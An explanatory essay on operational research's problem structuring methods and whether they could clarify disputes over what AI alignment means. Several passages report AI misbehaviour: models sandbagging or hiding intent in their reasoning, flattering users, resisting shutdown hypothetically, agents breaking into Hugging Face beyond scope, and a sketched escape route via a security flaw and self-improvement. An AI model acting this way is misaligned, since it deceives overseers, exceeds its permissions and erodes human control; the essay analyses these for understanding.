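# Problem structuring methods and the disputes over the AI alignment problem

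## Background: alignment, operational research and methods for disputed problems

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to, but researchers disagree about what the problem is. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find that papers differ on both what should be aligned (a chatbot's answers, say, or the goals of some future system more capable than its makers) and what it should be aligned with. They argue that a measure that advances alignment in one sense can set it back in another. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects to treating alignment as only an engineering problem, because that leaves out who gets to set the objectives and who bears the risks when they fail. Researchers can therefore accept the same experimental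 result and still disagree about whether it concerns alignment.

Operational research (OR) applies scientific, mostly mathematical analysis to decisions in organisations. It also includes a family of workshop methods, called problem structuring methods (PSMs), for groups whose members dispute how to define the situation they face. The group works with a facilitator to build a shared, mostly qualitative model of that situation. PSMs took shape between the 1960s and the 1980s, and companies, health services and governments have used them on matters unrelated to AI. Few, if any, full applications to alignment are on record, so the evidence on whether PSMs could clarify the disputes over alignment comes from case reports and experiments in other fields, and from debates about AI risk whose organisers used related techniques.

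### Operational research and the trouble with objectives

Modern operational research began in Britain during the Second World War, to support early radar systems. Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, trace its spread into manufacturing and mining after the war and into transport from the 1960s. Airlines, railways and online retailers now depend on it to run at their present scale.

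The characteristic tool of operational research is the optimisation model. An analyst writes down the set X of things an organisation could do and an objective function f that scores each of them on a measure such as cost or delay. The analyst then searches for the option x with the best score f(x). The simplex method, which George Dantzig conceived in 1947, does this search when f and the limits on X are linear.

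Someone must specify f and X before the search can begin. If two departments bring different objectives, f₁ and f₂, the mathematics yields a best option for each but no basis for choosing between them. An analyst can combine the two as w·f₁ + (1 − w)·f₂, but the departments will then disagree about the weight w. The analyst cannot count on finding a neutral formula either. Petropoulos and colleagues cite impossibility theorems showing that once people's beliefs and preferences differ enough, there may be no coherent way to aggregate them that respects even Pareto efficiency, the principle that a group should not pass over an option that everyone prefers.

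C. West Churchman, who had helped to found operational research, criticised the field's practice on moral grounds. His two-page editorial *Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967) took up a term that the design theorist Horst Rittel had used in a seminar. "Wicked" problems are ill-formulated social problems with confusing information and many clients and decision makers whose values conflict. Operational researchers tended to carve off a piece of such a problem, solve it and leave the rest to a manager. Churchman wrote that this tames only the growl, so that "the wicked problem no longer shows its teeth before it bites." An analyst can tell the manager that the rest is unsolved, but Churchman doubted that the warning would do much good, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that most of the problem is under control. He thought the deception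 most serious where it leads people to believe that something dangerous is safe.

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that planners cannot first agree on a social problem and then optimise the solution. Early industrial planners could concentrate on efficiency, meaning the performance of a specified task with few resources, because people found it fairly easy to agree on tasks such as paving streets and supplying houses with clean water. Poverty is harder to define. If it means low income, the cause may lie in the national economy or in workers' skills. If it lies in skills, the schools become part of the problem; if ill health keeps people from working, so do the clinics. Each diagnosis implies a treatment, so people who want different treatments will describe different problems, and there is no earlier, neutral stage at which they could have settled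 the description. Of the ten properties that Rittel and Webber ascribe to wicked problems, this lack of a definitive formulation had the most influence on the methods that followed.

Russell Ackoff was a leading figure in the profession he attacked. He had been president of the American OR society in the 1950s and had written one of the first textbooks with Churchman and a third colleague, according to INFORMS's *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (2009). In *The Future of Operational Research is Past*, Ackoff (1979) criticised the field's whole practice of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems*, that managers face "complex systems of changing problems that interact with each other", which he called messes, rather than independent problems. He also wrongly pronounced American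 OR dead. Gilbert Laporte, introducing the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, suggests that Ackoff overreacted and describes the field as richer than ever in theory and applications. But many of its great successes, such as scheduling aircraft or routing parcels, involve tasks whose purpose is mostly agreed on by the people involved, so they do not answer Ackoff's complaint about tasks whose purpose is disputed.

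Peter Checkland reached a similar view through failed projects. After fifteen years in the chemical industry, he joined the systems engineering department at Lancaster University at the end of the 1960s. There he led a programme of action research, in which researchers work on a client's real difficulty and revise their method as the work proceeds. Systems engineers start from a stated objective and design a system to meet it. For Concorde, the stated objective was a supersonic airliner. According to *Peter Checkland*, an account of his ideas by the consultancy Vanguard Method, the project also had an underlying political objective. Britain was applying to join the European Community against a French veto and wanted to show that it took joint ventures with France seriously. A diplomat might tolerate a delay that an engineer would count as failure. Checkland concluded that such a project always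 involves several worldviews, or sets of assumptions that make an activity seem worth doing, and he built soft systems methodology around that observation.

Others had been developing methods too, at first without much contact. The label "problem structuring methods" dates from the early 1980s, and Jonathan Rosenhead's 1989 book, *Rational Analysis for a Problematic World*, collected the main ones. *Setting the Agenda*, a chapter in the later book *Problem Structuring*, traces the methods to a fear among some in OR that the discipline would lose its relevance to policy if it only matched ready-made solutions to a list of familiar problems. The methods caught on in Britain and elsewhere in Europe but remained almost absent from teaching and journals in the United States. In *Introduction to the Special Issue*, Mingers and Rosenhead (2011) attribute this partly to the editorial policies of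 prestigious American journals and to young academics' need to publish in them.

"Soft OR" means nearly the same thing as "PSMs". Mingers and Rosenhead use it slightly more broadly, for any decision method that combines models with facilitated participation, but the difference matters little.

### The working parts of a problem structuring method

A PSM starts with a group of stakeholders, people who can affect a decision or are affected by it. Each has a partial view of the situation. Mingers and Rosenhead hold that all of these views are relevant and that no single one is the basis for the "right" model. This is the main break with traditional OR, in which an analyst gathers information from the client, then goes away to build the model.

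The facilitator is meant to run the procedure and the model-building without deciding the content. In practice, facilitators can still influence the content, because when they write a participant's remark on the wall they choose its wording and position, and both choices can tilt the discussion. The model's ordinary language and simple diagrams give some protection, since the person who made the remark can see what the facilitator has done with it and object.

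That model is usually a drawing. In a causal map, for example, arrows link short statements, and an arrow from one statement to another means that the first helps to bring about the second. Ackermann and Eden (2011), in *Negotiation in Strategy Making Teams*, describe the use of such maps in a multinational corporation. Within a single month, three management teams of eight or nine people each met separately to work out a strategy, and then all three met together. For about 70 per cent of each session, the managers anonymously typed statements and arrows into their own consoles while a projector showed the growing map to the whole room. Such maps often contain several hundred statements and links.

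Ackermann and Eden call the projected map a "transitional object" because the group keeps changing it as they talk, and because it is meant to help the participants change too. The idea rests on George Kelly's personal construct theory, which holds that people make sense of events through their own systems of concepts and change their minds by elaborating those systems. In an ordinary argument, a manager who hears an unwelcome claim has to answer at once, usually directly to the colleague who made it. With a map, the manager can read the claim alongside its supposed causes and consequences, wait, and then add an arrow or a qualification. Nobody loses face when the claim is amended, because it is now part of the map. Ackermann and Eden expect people to change their minds in small steps this way.

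Their data only partly support this theory of why maps help. The computer logs recorded what the managers typed, which the two researchers call a surrogate for what the managers thought. The managers also worked for one corporation and had to agree on a common strategy. Alignment researchers at rival laboratories, or researchers who think those laboratories should not exist, would have less reason to change their positions.

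A PSM need not end in consensus. It can end instead in what Checkland calls accommodation, which Checkland and Poulter (2010) describe in *Soft Systems Methodology* as a version of the changed situation that people with conflicting worldviews could live with. The change has to be arguably desirable and also feasible for these particular people, given their history and politics. Checkland and Poulter advise facilitators not to expect the worldviews to go away, or even to want them to, since the clash between them is a source of energy and ideas. Ackermann and Eden do not look for complete consensus either. They suggest, as a modest sign of success, that each participant finds the others' actions after the meeting less surprising than they otherwise would have.

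In AI, an accommodation might mean that two researchers keep opposite views on the likelihood of catastrophe but support the same test of a model before its release. Some systems thinkers distrust accommodation as an aim. They argue that a step most people can live with will usually be small and will lead people to accept the arrangements that caused the problem.

### How a PSM differs from a model, a survey and a meeting

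Suppose cars jam the street outside a primary school every morning. The head teacher fears an accident, the neighbours want their driveways clear, and some parents have eight minutes to drop off a child and get to work.

An OR analyst could build an optimisation model of the queue and find the staggered starting times that minimise the average wait. This would help the parents in a hurry, but it would do nothing for a neighbour who thinks far fewer families should drive, because the analyst took the number of cars as given.

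The school could instead send out a questionnaire to learn how many families favour a larger drop-off bay. But whoever wrote the questions would choose the options, and respondents would not hear one another's reasons, so a parent who might change her mind after learning about the driveways would not get the chance.

Or the head teacher could call a meeting and chair it. Rouwette and Franco observe in *Engaged Decision Making* (2024) that the chair of an ordinary meeting typically has an opinion on the topic, and so has to manage the procedure and the content at the same time. They also report the common complaint that people say the more important things in the hallway. They grant that a well-run meeting can be productive, but they worry about important decisions on which the members' views and goals differ. In those cases, the group may settle too early on a narrow view of the situation,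 or air every view and find no way forward.

In a problem structuring method (PSM), someone with no stake in the street would run the session. One parent says she would let her son walk if the road were safer. The facilitator puts the remark on the wall and asks about the reasons behind it. A neighbour draws an arrow from "cars on the pavement" to "walking is dangerous", and another parent extends it to "more families drive" and then back to the cars. This loop, which nobody had in mind beforehand, connects the neighbours' grievance to the parents'. The group might then agree to a one-term trial in which parents drop their children at a supermarket car park and volunteers walk them the rest of the way, even though the head teacher still thinks the problem is safety and the neighbours still think it is traffic. But if the parents with eight minutes to spare stay away from the session, the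 map will lack their constraint and the trial may collapse in its first week.

The queue model may still be useful once the group knows what it wants to try. Mingers and Rosenhead regard the two kinds of OR as complementary. They say that soft OR could not schedule an oil refinery, and that dynamic programming, a mathematical technique for optimising sequences of decisions, could not help a mixed group agree on which part of a shared difficulty to tackle.

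### The main methods

The family has no agreed boundary, but a few methods account for most of the practice and discussion:

- Soft systems methodology (SSM): participants spell out the worldviews behind a dispute, model the activities that each would require and use the models to debate changes.
- Strategic options development and analysis (SODA): a facilitator maps each person's reasoning in an interview and merges the maps for the group to work on.
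- Strategic choice approach (SCA): a group looks at connected decisions together and settles which to take now and which to leave until it knows more.
- Strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST): opposing subgroups set out and challenge the assumptions on which their preferred strategies depend.
- Group model building (GMB): a group draws, and sometimes simulates, a diagram of causes and feedback loops.
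- Robustness analysis: a group compares first steps by how many acceptable futures each would keep open.

Practitioners often combine these methods with one another or with mathematical models, which makes it hard to tell what each method contributed to a result. Checkland went further in a 1990 book with Jim Scholes, questioning whether anyone could meaningfully measure a method's value in a unique situation, as Petropoulos and colleagues note. For example, a school cannot go through the same term both with and without a workshop. Researchers have tried to address this problem by comparing many cases and running controlled experiments, which sacrifices some realism.

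## What people in the alignment debate disagree about

The alignment debate involves three kinds of disagreement, often within a single argument, and a workshop can help with only some of them. Researchers who use the same word for different things need to define their terms. If they disagree about something measurable, they need to measure it. If one of them would lose her funding by conceding, a shared diagram may not change her position.

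The press usually describes the debate by its camps. Kaste (2025) reported for NPR on the "AI Doomers", including Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who says that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. Jha and colleagues quote two prominent sceptics: the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who finds such worries "ridiculously overblown", and the linguist Emily Bender, who calls them "nonsense". Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) adds people alarmed by the practical problems that chatbots and deepfake generators already cause. But a person's camp is only a rough guide to their reasons, so finding out where people disagree requires looking at their arguments. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist, and Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator,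 took the same side on an AI bill.

### Three ideals under one name

In the machine-learning literature, Jha and colleagues find three main answers, which they call ideals, to the question of what to align and what to align it with.

Under task reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what people want. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used the word this way when it described language models as "not aligned with their users" because their outputs could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. In this sense, a model that invents a legal citation is misaligned, and making it more competent improves its alignment.

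Social judiciousness is a different standard, under which a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable social trends in the setting where people use it. A recommender system that maximises clicks, exactly as its owner intended, can still fail this test by making its users addicted or polarised. Jha and colleagues separate two sources of such failures, flawed training data and malicious or powerful users, because the remedies differ. Their example is facial recognition that works badly on darker skin. More varied training data would correct the bias, but it would also make the software more effective for police uses that critics object to.

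The third ideal, takeover avoidance, concerns future systems more capable than people. Such a system might pursue an objective that nobody intended, and would then have an incentive to hide it until people could no longer interfere. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in research on this danger, around 2016. Academics and companies working on other problems adopted the phrase later.

| Ideal | What to align | What to align it with | Harm feared |
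|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Measurable behaviour on a task | Developers' intentions | Not based on a particular harm |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in real use | An outside moral or social standard | From incompetence or from competence |
| Takeover avoidance | The objective of a very capable future system | Any objective that does not lead to takeover | From misdirected competence |

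The last column shows why the ideals can conflict. Each kind of harm belongs to a threat model, an account of how AI could cause harm that is specific enough to suggest what would prevent it. Someone worried about misinformation wants fewer hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, but someone worried about AI takeover may object to work on reducing them because it makes the system more competent. A model with a more accurate picture of its own situation could be better at scheming against its overseers, or at "sandbagging", underperforming on purpose in a safety test. On this view, reducing hallucinations is welcome only alongside specific countermeasures.

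Task reliability can conflict with takeover avoidance in another way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If developers train a model until that reasoning contains nothing objectionable, its behaviour looks better, but it may only have learned to hide its intent.

Jha and colleagues argue that these conflicts are possible but do not measure them. They list as an open question how often reducing hallucinations also improves abilities useful for deception. They also concede that some work serves several ideals at once, such as filtering dangerous or biased material out of training data. Outside evaluation of models is another example, although an auditor may test for demographic bias when the real worry is a model that can copy itself.

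They claim that if any measure advances one ideal and sets back another, no single ideal can unify the two. This seems too strong. When a drug helps the heart but harms the liver, the doctor has to weigh one effect against the other, but health can still be a single goal. A sceptic could say the same of alignment. Even so, laboratories have to decide which work to pay for, and they can't work that out from the word "alignment" alone.

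### Six problems, or one project with a finish line

An earlier list is longer. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, names six problems, each of which some people call "the Alignment Problem":

1. avoiding a takeover by AI agents that have come to pursue goals of their own;
2. making the way AI processes information intelligible to people;
3. getting AI to solve problems as its users or designers specify them;
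4. ensuring that AI strengthens human agency and does not erode it;
5. getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much people want them;
6. ensuring that AI leads to good outcomes for society in the long term.

Grietzer drew on internal writings by Tushita Jha, who later became the first author of the position paper on the three ideals, so the two lists are not independent. The longer list comes with an account of how people get from six problems to one. Anyone who treats one problem as central relies on a theory of how it relates to the other five, and using the word "alignment" lets them leave that theory unstated.

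Grietzer's main example is what he calls the Berkeley Model, after a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. It reduces everything to the fifth problem. Under this model, an AI that has learned human values is safe and will bring about a good future, while one that has not will try to take over. Grietzer doubts that complete knowledge of human values is necessary, because people treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends care about. He also doubts that it is sufficient, because an AI could understand those values perfectly and not care about them.

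Grietzer also describes a familiar quarrel in which many mainstream researchers call work on the third problem "alignment", while researchers concerned with takeover dismiss it as ordinary product improvement with a safety label. In his view, both sides should say whether they think progress on the third problem helps with the first. One reader objected that broad labels are useful, because "ethics" still conveys something even though it covers both the allocation of donated organs and the question of whether moral claims can be true. That is fair, but philosophers who study organ allocation rarely have to persuade funders that their topic is the whole of ethics.

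Friederich and Dung object to the idea of a single project. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), they examine the suggestion that people should "solve the alignment problem" to prevent a takeover. A framing is a view of what the problem is, what belongs to it and what would count as improvement. This one takes its name from the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, which had one goal and an unmistakable test of success. Friederich and Dung identify five assumptions behind it:

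- Alignment is binary, so a system either has it or lacks it.
- It is a natural kind, a category that exists in the world independently of people's purposes, as gold does.
- It is mainly a technical and scientific problem.
- People can realistically achieve it.
- Researchers can state clearly how to measure it.

Any of these may be false, they argue, and together they may bias society towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. For example, a company that believes alignment can be completed can promise to complete it before release, and a government can then fund development without asking whether anyone should build the system. But the same framing could also slow development, because someone who thinks alignment is all-or-nothing and far from solved has good reason to want a halt. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how hard people think the problem is. *Why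 "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* addresses the separate question of whether anyone could ever "solve" alignment, and answers no, partly because the AI and the human aims it should match both keep changing.

### Where public arguments about AI risk diverge

These papers analyse concepts, using examples their authors chose. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) instead analyses 463 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from 2018 to April 2025, an interview programme whose guests often talk for two or three hours. Three language models did most of the analysis. One divided the transcripts by topic. The other two separately summarised what each guest said about AI and reconstructed the reasoning, and the first then compared and merged their versions.

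Each piece of reasoning consists of a conclusion and its premises. The models sorted the premises into five types: factual claims (such as "crime has increased by 5%"), causal claims (such as "increasing police patrols will reduce crime"), forecasts, definitions and moral judgements. They also filled in premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unstated. This process produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI.

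Of these, 26 were optimistic about the risk of human extinction and 43 were pessimistic. Truong and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, and the models found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. For each of those, they looked for the "root divergence", the earliest conflict between the two arguments that did not depend on another conflict. In one pair, LeCun held that people can control the behaviour of AI through its design, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, held that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Their other differences over safety followed from this conflict.

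| Type of premise | Share of root divergences | Share expected from how often the type occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Factual | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional | 17% | 4% |
| Moral | 1% | 15% |

Speakers rarely disagreed over moral premises. When Truong and colleagues grouped the causal disputes, they found the same disagreement throughout, between those who see AI as something people design and those who see it as something that emerges from training with properties nobody planned. In 39 disagreements about jobs, 59 per cent of the roots were causal and none were moral. Most of these causal disputes were about whether the history of earlier technologies is a reliable guide.

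A September 2026 revision adds a debate about AI in social relationships, where values matter more. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, said that 80 per cent of its conversations make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute such figures in his own interview, but he valued human company more.

The near-absence of moral disagreement about extinction is striking, but the procedure could have produced some of it. Speakers left more than 90 per cent of their moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. For Yampolskiy, they supplied the premise that the destruction of humanity is bad, which nobody on the other side would deny. A disagreement about how much risk a given benefit justifies could easily disappear this way. Truong and colleagues also cite earlier work by two of them, which found that language models tend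 to attribute conflicts to causal beliefs too often, an error that would favour their main result.

The numbers are also less firm than they look. The 1,072 pairs come from only 69 conclusions, each used dozens of times, so they are far from independent. The first version also refers to 518 causal root divergences about extinction, which would be 48 per cent of the pairs, not 37. It allowed one root per pair, whereas the revision allows several. In the revision, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio disagree about jobs at four roots, two of them about values. The number of moral disagreements found evidently depends on the rules for counting them.

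The choice of podcast also affected whose views were included. About 88 per cent of the guests who discussed AI risk were men, and more than 60 per cent were academics or technology executives. People who had lost a job or a benefit because of an algorithm might have started from different premises.

### Six kinds of disagreement

Combining Truong and colleagues' types with the conflicts that Jha, Grietzer and others describe gives six kinds of disagreement. A real dispute usually contains several kinds, which need different remedies.

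Some disputes are about words. For example, a laboratory may announce progress on alignment because its model follows instructions more reliably, and a critic may reply that this is not alignment. If both agree to call it "task reliability", they can settle that part of the dispute without an experiment. People also define "AI safety" differently. *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (Axios, 2024) compares the term to "election integrity", which everyone supports but people define in different ways.

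More data help most with disputes about facts and forecasts. One factual question is whether reducing hallucinations makes today's models better at deception, which researchers could test by comparing versions of a model before and after the change. The dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy is harder to settle because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. LeCun expects general intelligence to arrive gradually and safety to improve along with it, as happened with jet engines. Yampolskiy thinks that a single failure could be irreversible. Truong and colleagues expect experiments or simulations to answer some questions, such as what a regulation would do. They think research can only narrow the range of plausible answers to others, such as whether safeguards will work on more capable systems. They doubt that evidence can do much to settle whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous. Forecasting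 studies have examined some of the same disputes, with mixed success in bringing people closer to agreement.

People may also disagree about standards of evidence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that claims about extinction are not science because nobody can test them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI takeover since the early 2000s, described how a system in training could find a security flaw, reach the internet, move to less closely watched computers and improve itself there. Yudkowsky considers a coherent mechanism a reason to worry now, while Andreessen wants a testable hypothesis first. New data would help only if they agreed beforehand on what would count as evidence. If a model broke out of a test environment, for example, they could still disagree about whether this supported the larger claim or only showed that the environment was badly built.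 Jha and colleagues add that speculation is a matter of degree, since claims about what a deployed chatbot does to society also go well beyond measurements of the chatbot.

One example of a conflict of values is whether a chatbot should contradict a user who is convinced that he has made a scientific breakthrough. Telling him that he is wrong may keep him from sinking further into a delusion. But it also gives an AI company some power over what people believe, which Jha and colleagues point out could worry those who fear that humans will gradually lose influence to AI. Researchers could estimate how many users come to harm under each policy, but that would not determine how much harm is acceptable for the sake of leaving people to their own opinions.

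A boundary judgement is a decision about which people, facts and concerns count as part of the problem. In predictive policing, where software uses past arrests to forecast crime, an engineer might consider only the model and its data. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* also includes the communities that the police watch, who are the most affected and have the least opportunity to correct the system. On that account, software can be accurate and transparent but still misaligned because it serves one group at another's expense. Data can show who bears the consequences, but people have to decide whether those communities' complaint belongs to alignment research or to local politics.

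Finally, the participants have different interests. Andreessen warned in 2023 that AI regulation could create "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" protected from start-ups, as Fortune reported in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023). His firm invests in start-ups, so he stood to gain from the opposite policy. Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, a funder he calls a major player in the story he tells. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong. Financial records can show who would profit from a rule, but they don't remove the incentive, and dealing with it takes bargaining, disclosure rules or a different decision maker.

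### The case that the dispute is mainly factual

Some would say that this list overemphasizes framing, and that the dispute is mainly about whether a takeover is likely. Jha and colleagues come close to this view themselves, despite their effort to distinguish ideals. They write that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another ideal must find takeover implausible. That is a disagreement about facts, which fits the finding that speakers seldom disagreed about moral premises.

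There is a serious argument that people's framing of the alignment problem follows from their estimate of the danger. Suppose researchers established beyond doubt that the next generation of models would try to escape human control. Most people who now regard takeover as a distraction would presumably change their minds quickly, whatever they had thought "alignment" meant. If this argument is right, there is much less need for problem structuring methods, and money spent on workshops about framing would do more good if it went to experiments on deception or better forecasts.

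People's priorities don't reliably show what they believe. A researcher may think an AI takeover is possible but work on biased software because she knows of nothing useful she could do about takeover, or because many others are already working on it. Two people can also agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent but disagree about whether to build the system, because one of them gives more weight to the diseases it might cure.

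Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that empirical alignment research is strongly value-laden and that the field handles this badly. Values can enter a test for deception, for instance, because someone has to decide how many false alarms to tolerate. That decision depends on whether it seems worse to delay a harmless model or to release a dangerous one. A researcher who fears AI takeover and a developer with a product to launch could set different thresholds and report different results from the same data.

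The factual view is most convincing for the argument between people who fear an AI takeover and people who think it fanciful. They probably disagree mainly because they estimate its likelihood differently. A workshop could help them identify which belief divides them, but it could not settle who is right. The factual view is much less convincing for disputes over who sets an AI system's objectives. Residents of a neighbourhood under predictive policing, for example, would have the same complaint even if someone proved that no AI could ever escape human control.

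## Whether alignment is a wicked problem

The theoretical argument for using PSMs on alignment is that alignment is a wicked problem and PSMs are the right methods for wicked problems. Both claims need qualifying. Alignment as a whole has some of the ten properties that Rittel and Webber ascribed to wicked problems, but many parts of it do not, and people who accept the label have proposed quite different remedies.

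In plain words, the ten properties are:

1. Nobody can state the problem completely before starting on solutions.
2. Nothing in the problem shows that the work is finished. People stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
3. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false.
4. No test settles whether a solution worked, because its consequences keep arriving.
5. Every attempt counts, because people cannot undo it and start again.
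6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions.
7. Every case is unique in some way that may matter more than its likeness to earlier cases.
8. People can regard the problem as a symptom of another one.
9. People can explain the problem in several ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy.
10. Planners have no right to be wrong. A scientist may propose a hypothesis that turns out to be false, but planners answer for what their decisions do to people.

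A problem can have only some of these properties. *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (2026), a position paper, treats wickedness as a matter of degree and turns the list into a diagnostic that researchers can use to ask how wicked their problem is and in what respects.

Properties 6, 7 and 8 are true of almost any problem worth arguing about, so they do little to set alignment apart. No engineer can list every possible bridge, every bankruptcy differs from the last one, and a doctor can trace a cough to smoking and the smoking to a stressful job. In a law-journal article, *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, Doker (2025) applies all ten properties to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or surpass people across many domains. Doker finds uniqueness perhaps the most apparent, since humanity has never met an intelligence equal to its own. But that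 novelty doesn't show that lessons from other fields, such as computer security, will fail to carry over.

Properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 concern what the problem is and what would count as success. A problem tends to have all of them or none. As Doker points out, a final test of a solution requires a definite formulation of the problem and a criterion for having solved it. Properties 5 and 10 concern mistakes that nobody can correct.

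### No agreed goal and no finishing line

Alignment as a whole has no agreed formulation, as its three competing ideals show. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives three reasons why "human values" cannot serve as a fixed target. People disagree about what AI should aim at. Even when they agree, developers have trouble finding out what people really want and what a given action will lead to. Values also change, and AI may help to change them. If people who work with AI agents every day become more willing to let them act alone, they will judge later systems by values that earlier systems helped to form.

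*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar case on philosophical grounds. It argues that data about what people value cannot establish what they ought to value, that their values conflict and often have no common measure, and that any fixed statement of those values will fit poorly in situations the AI system creates. The argument applies to specifications that people can no longer revise. It gives people a reason to keep revising their statement of what AI should do, but they can still write one.

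A reader of *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* replied that most societies already have a workable answer to whose values count: adults decide for themselves, unless they would seriously harm someone else. AI companies apply much the same principle in their rules for users. The principle covers many cases, but people still have to agree on what counts as harm, and they may well disagree about a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear.

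The essay is mostly about how alignment is never finished. It compares alignment to raising children, staying married and running an economy, all of which need constant adjustment. Großmann likewise objects to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's call to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, because it treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all.

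However, a need for constant upkeep doesn't make a problem wicked. City plumbing always needs repairs, but *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) uses it as its example of a problem that is not wicked, because engineers know how to design a good system. Everyone also agrees on what the pipes are for, whereas the people who maintain an AI system may disagree about what it should do.

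Großmann illustrates how hard it is to judge success by results. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have been aligned, judged by what its users knew and intended. If language models later caused severe harm, someone who judged by consequences could call the same invention misaligned, and it is unclear how many years that person should wait before deciding. Großmann would therefore fix the standard in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time, which makes a test possible, but only for people who accept the standard.

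### Whether there is a second chance

Rittel and Webber's fifth property of wicked problems comes from public works, where planners cannot build a motorway to see how it performs and then easily correct it. Whether attempts at alignment are similarly hard to correct depends on the threat model.

For people who fear an AI takeover, alignment is a wicked problem. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that researchers cannot rely on trial and error when an error could cause extinction, so they must solve alignment before they train AI agents capable enough to transform the world.

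Trial and error is normal practice for today's chatbots. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, the company withdrew it, although many users had rated the new personality highly. Doker's main illustration of the fifth property is also a chatbot, Microsoft's Tay, which learned from Twitter users who wrote to it. Within hours of its release in March 2016, users had taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Doker then asks what would have happened if Tay had possessed general intelligence and resisted the shutdown. Microsoft undid its actual mistake quickly, and the mistake becomes irreversible only in this hypothetical, so the example persuades only readers who already expect future systems to resist shutdown.

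Harm to society falls in between. Großmann cites a study of predictive policing. Officers record more crime wherever the software sends them, and the software learns from those records and sends even more officers to the same places. A city could quickly switch the software off, but the people police arrested because of it would still have criminal records. Rittel and Webber would probably call that a one-shot operation, although the city could choose better software next time.

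*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the word "wicked" only for the future task of steering a population of AI systems that carry out AI research and build ever more capable successors. It argues that this task is wicked because people can hardly define the requirements completely, each attempted solution changes the problem, and nobody can fully test the safeguards beforehand. It considers controlling a single AI system a fundamentally different challenge, on which researchers have made progress.

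If the takeover threat model is right, the fifth property is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't make a good case for holding a workshop. PSMs often lead to a provisional step that the group can review later, like the school's one-term trial. A group that gets only one attempt can't do that, and a compromise between a safe design and a dangerous one may still be dangerous.

### Parts of alignment with clear tests

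Leech and colleagues reviewed the ten problems that AI2050, a philanthropic programme, says AI researchers must get right by the middle of the century. They hold that problems mainly about facts should have near-optimal solutions once people agree on a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each outcome is. Overcoming the technical limits of current AI is such a problem, because researchers agree on how to tell whether a new system can do more than the last. Aligning AI with human goals is a better candidate for a wicked problem, because people judge the solutions by their own values. They illustrate this with AI governance, where a technology that helps informed voters control their government counts as progress only for people who prefer democracy.

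Leech and colleagues nevertheless claim that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of all ten problems are not wicked. That seems true of many parts of alignment. For instance, a laboratory can forbid its AI agents to attack computers outside a test and then check whether they obey. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent, whose written reasoning Großmann quotes, called the exploit "outside intended scope" but continued because its peers were doing the same. People can recognise this as a failure without comparing their worldviews.

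Whoever makes a problem precise also chooses what to leave out. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) defines a "strategic" alignment problem, separates it from "agnostic" catastrophes, which it classes as safe, and proves that most machine-learning algorithms then in practical use did not have the strategic problem. The proof answers the question as defined, but it offers little to someone worried about a biased hiring system or about the agents that companies would build a few years later. Churchman's old complaint about taming only the growl of a wicked problem would apply to anyone who took the theorem as a guarantee that AI was aligned.

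Großmann collects mathematical results that support the opposite view. It is NP-hard to decide whether a feed-forward network, a simple neural network in which signals travel in one direction, has a given alignment property on every possible input. Roughly, this means that no known method stays fast in all cases as the network grows. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable, so no procedure can answer it correctly every time. A finite number of tests also cannot, in general, certify what a system will do over an unlimited range of inputs. Very rare failures add up as well, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion.

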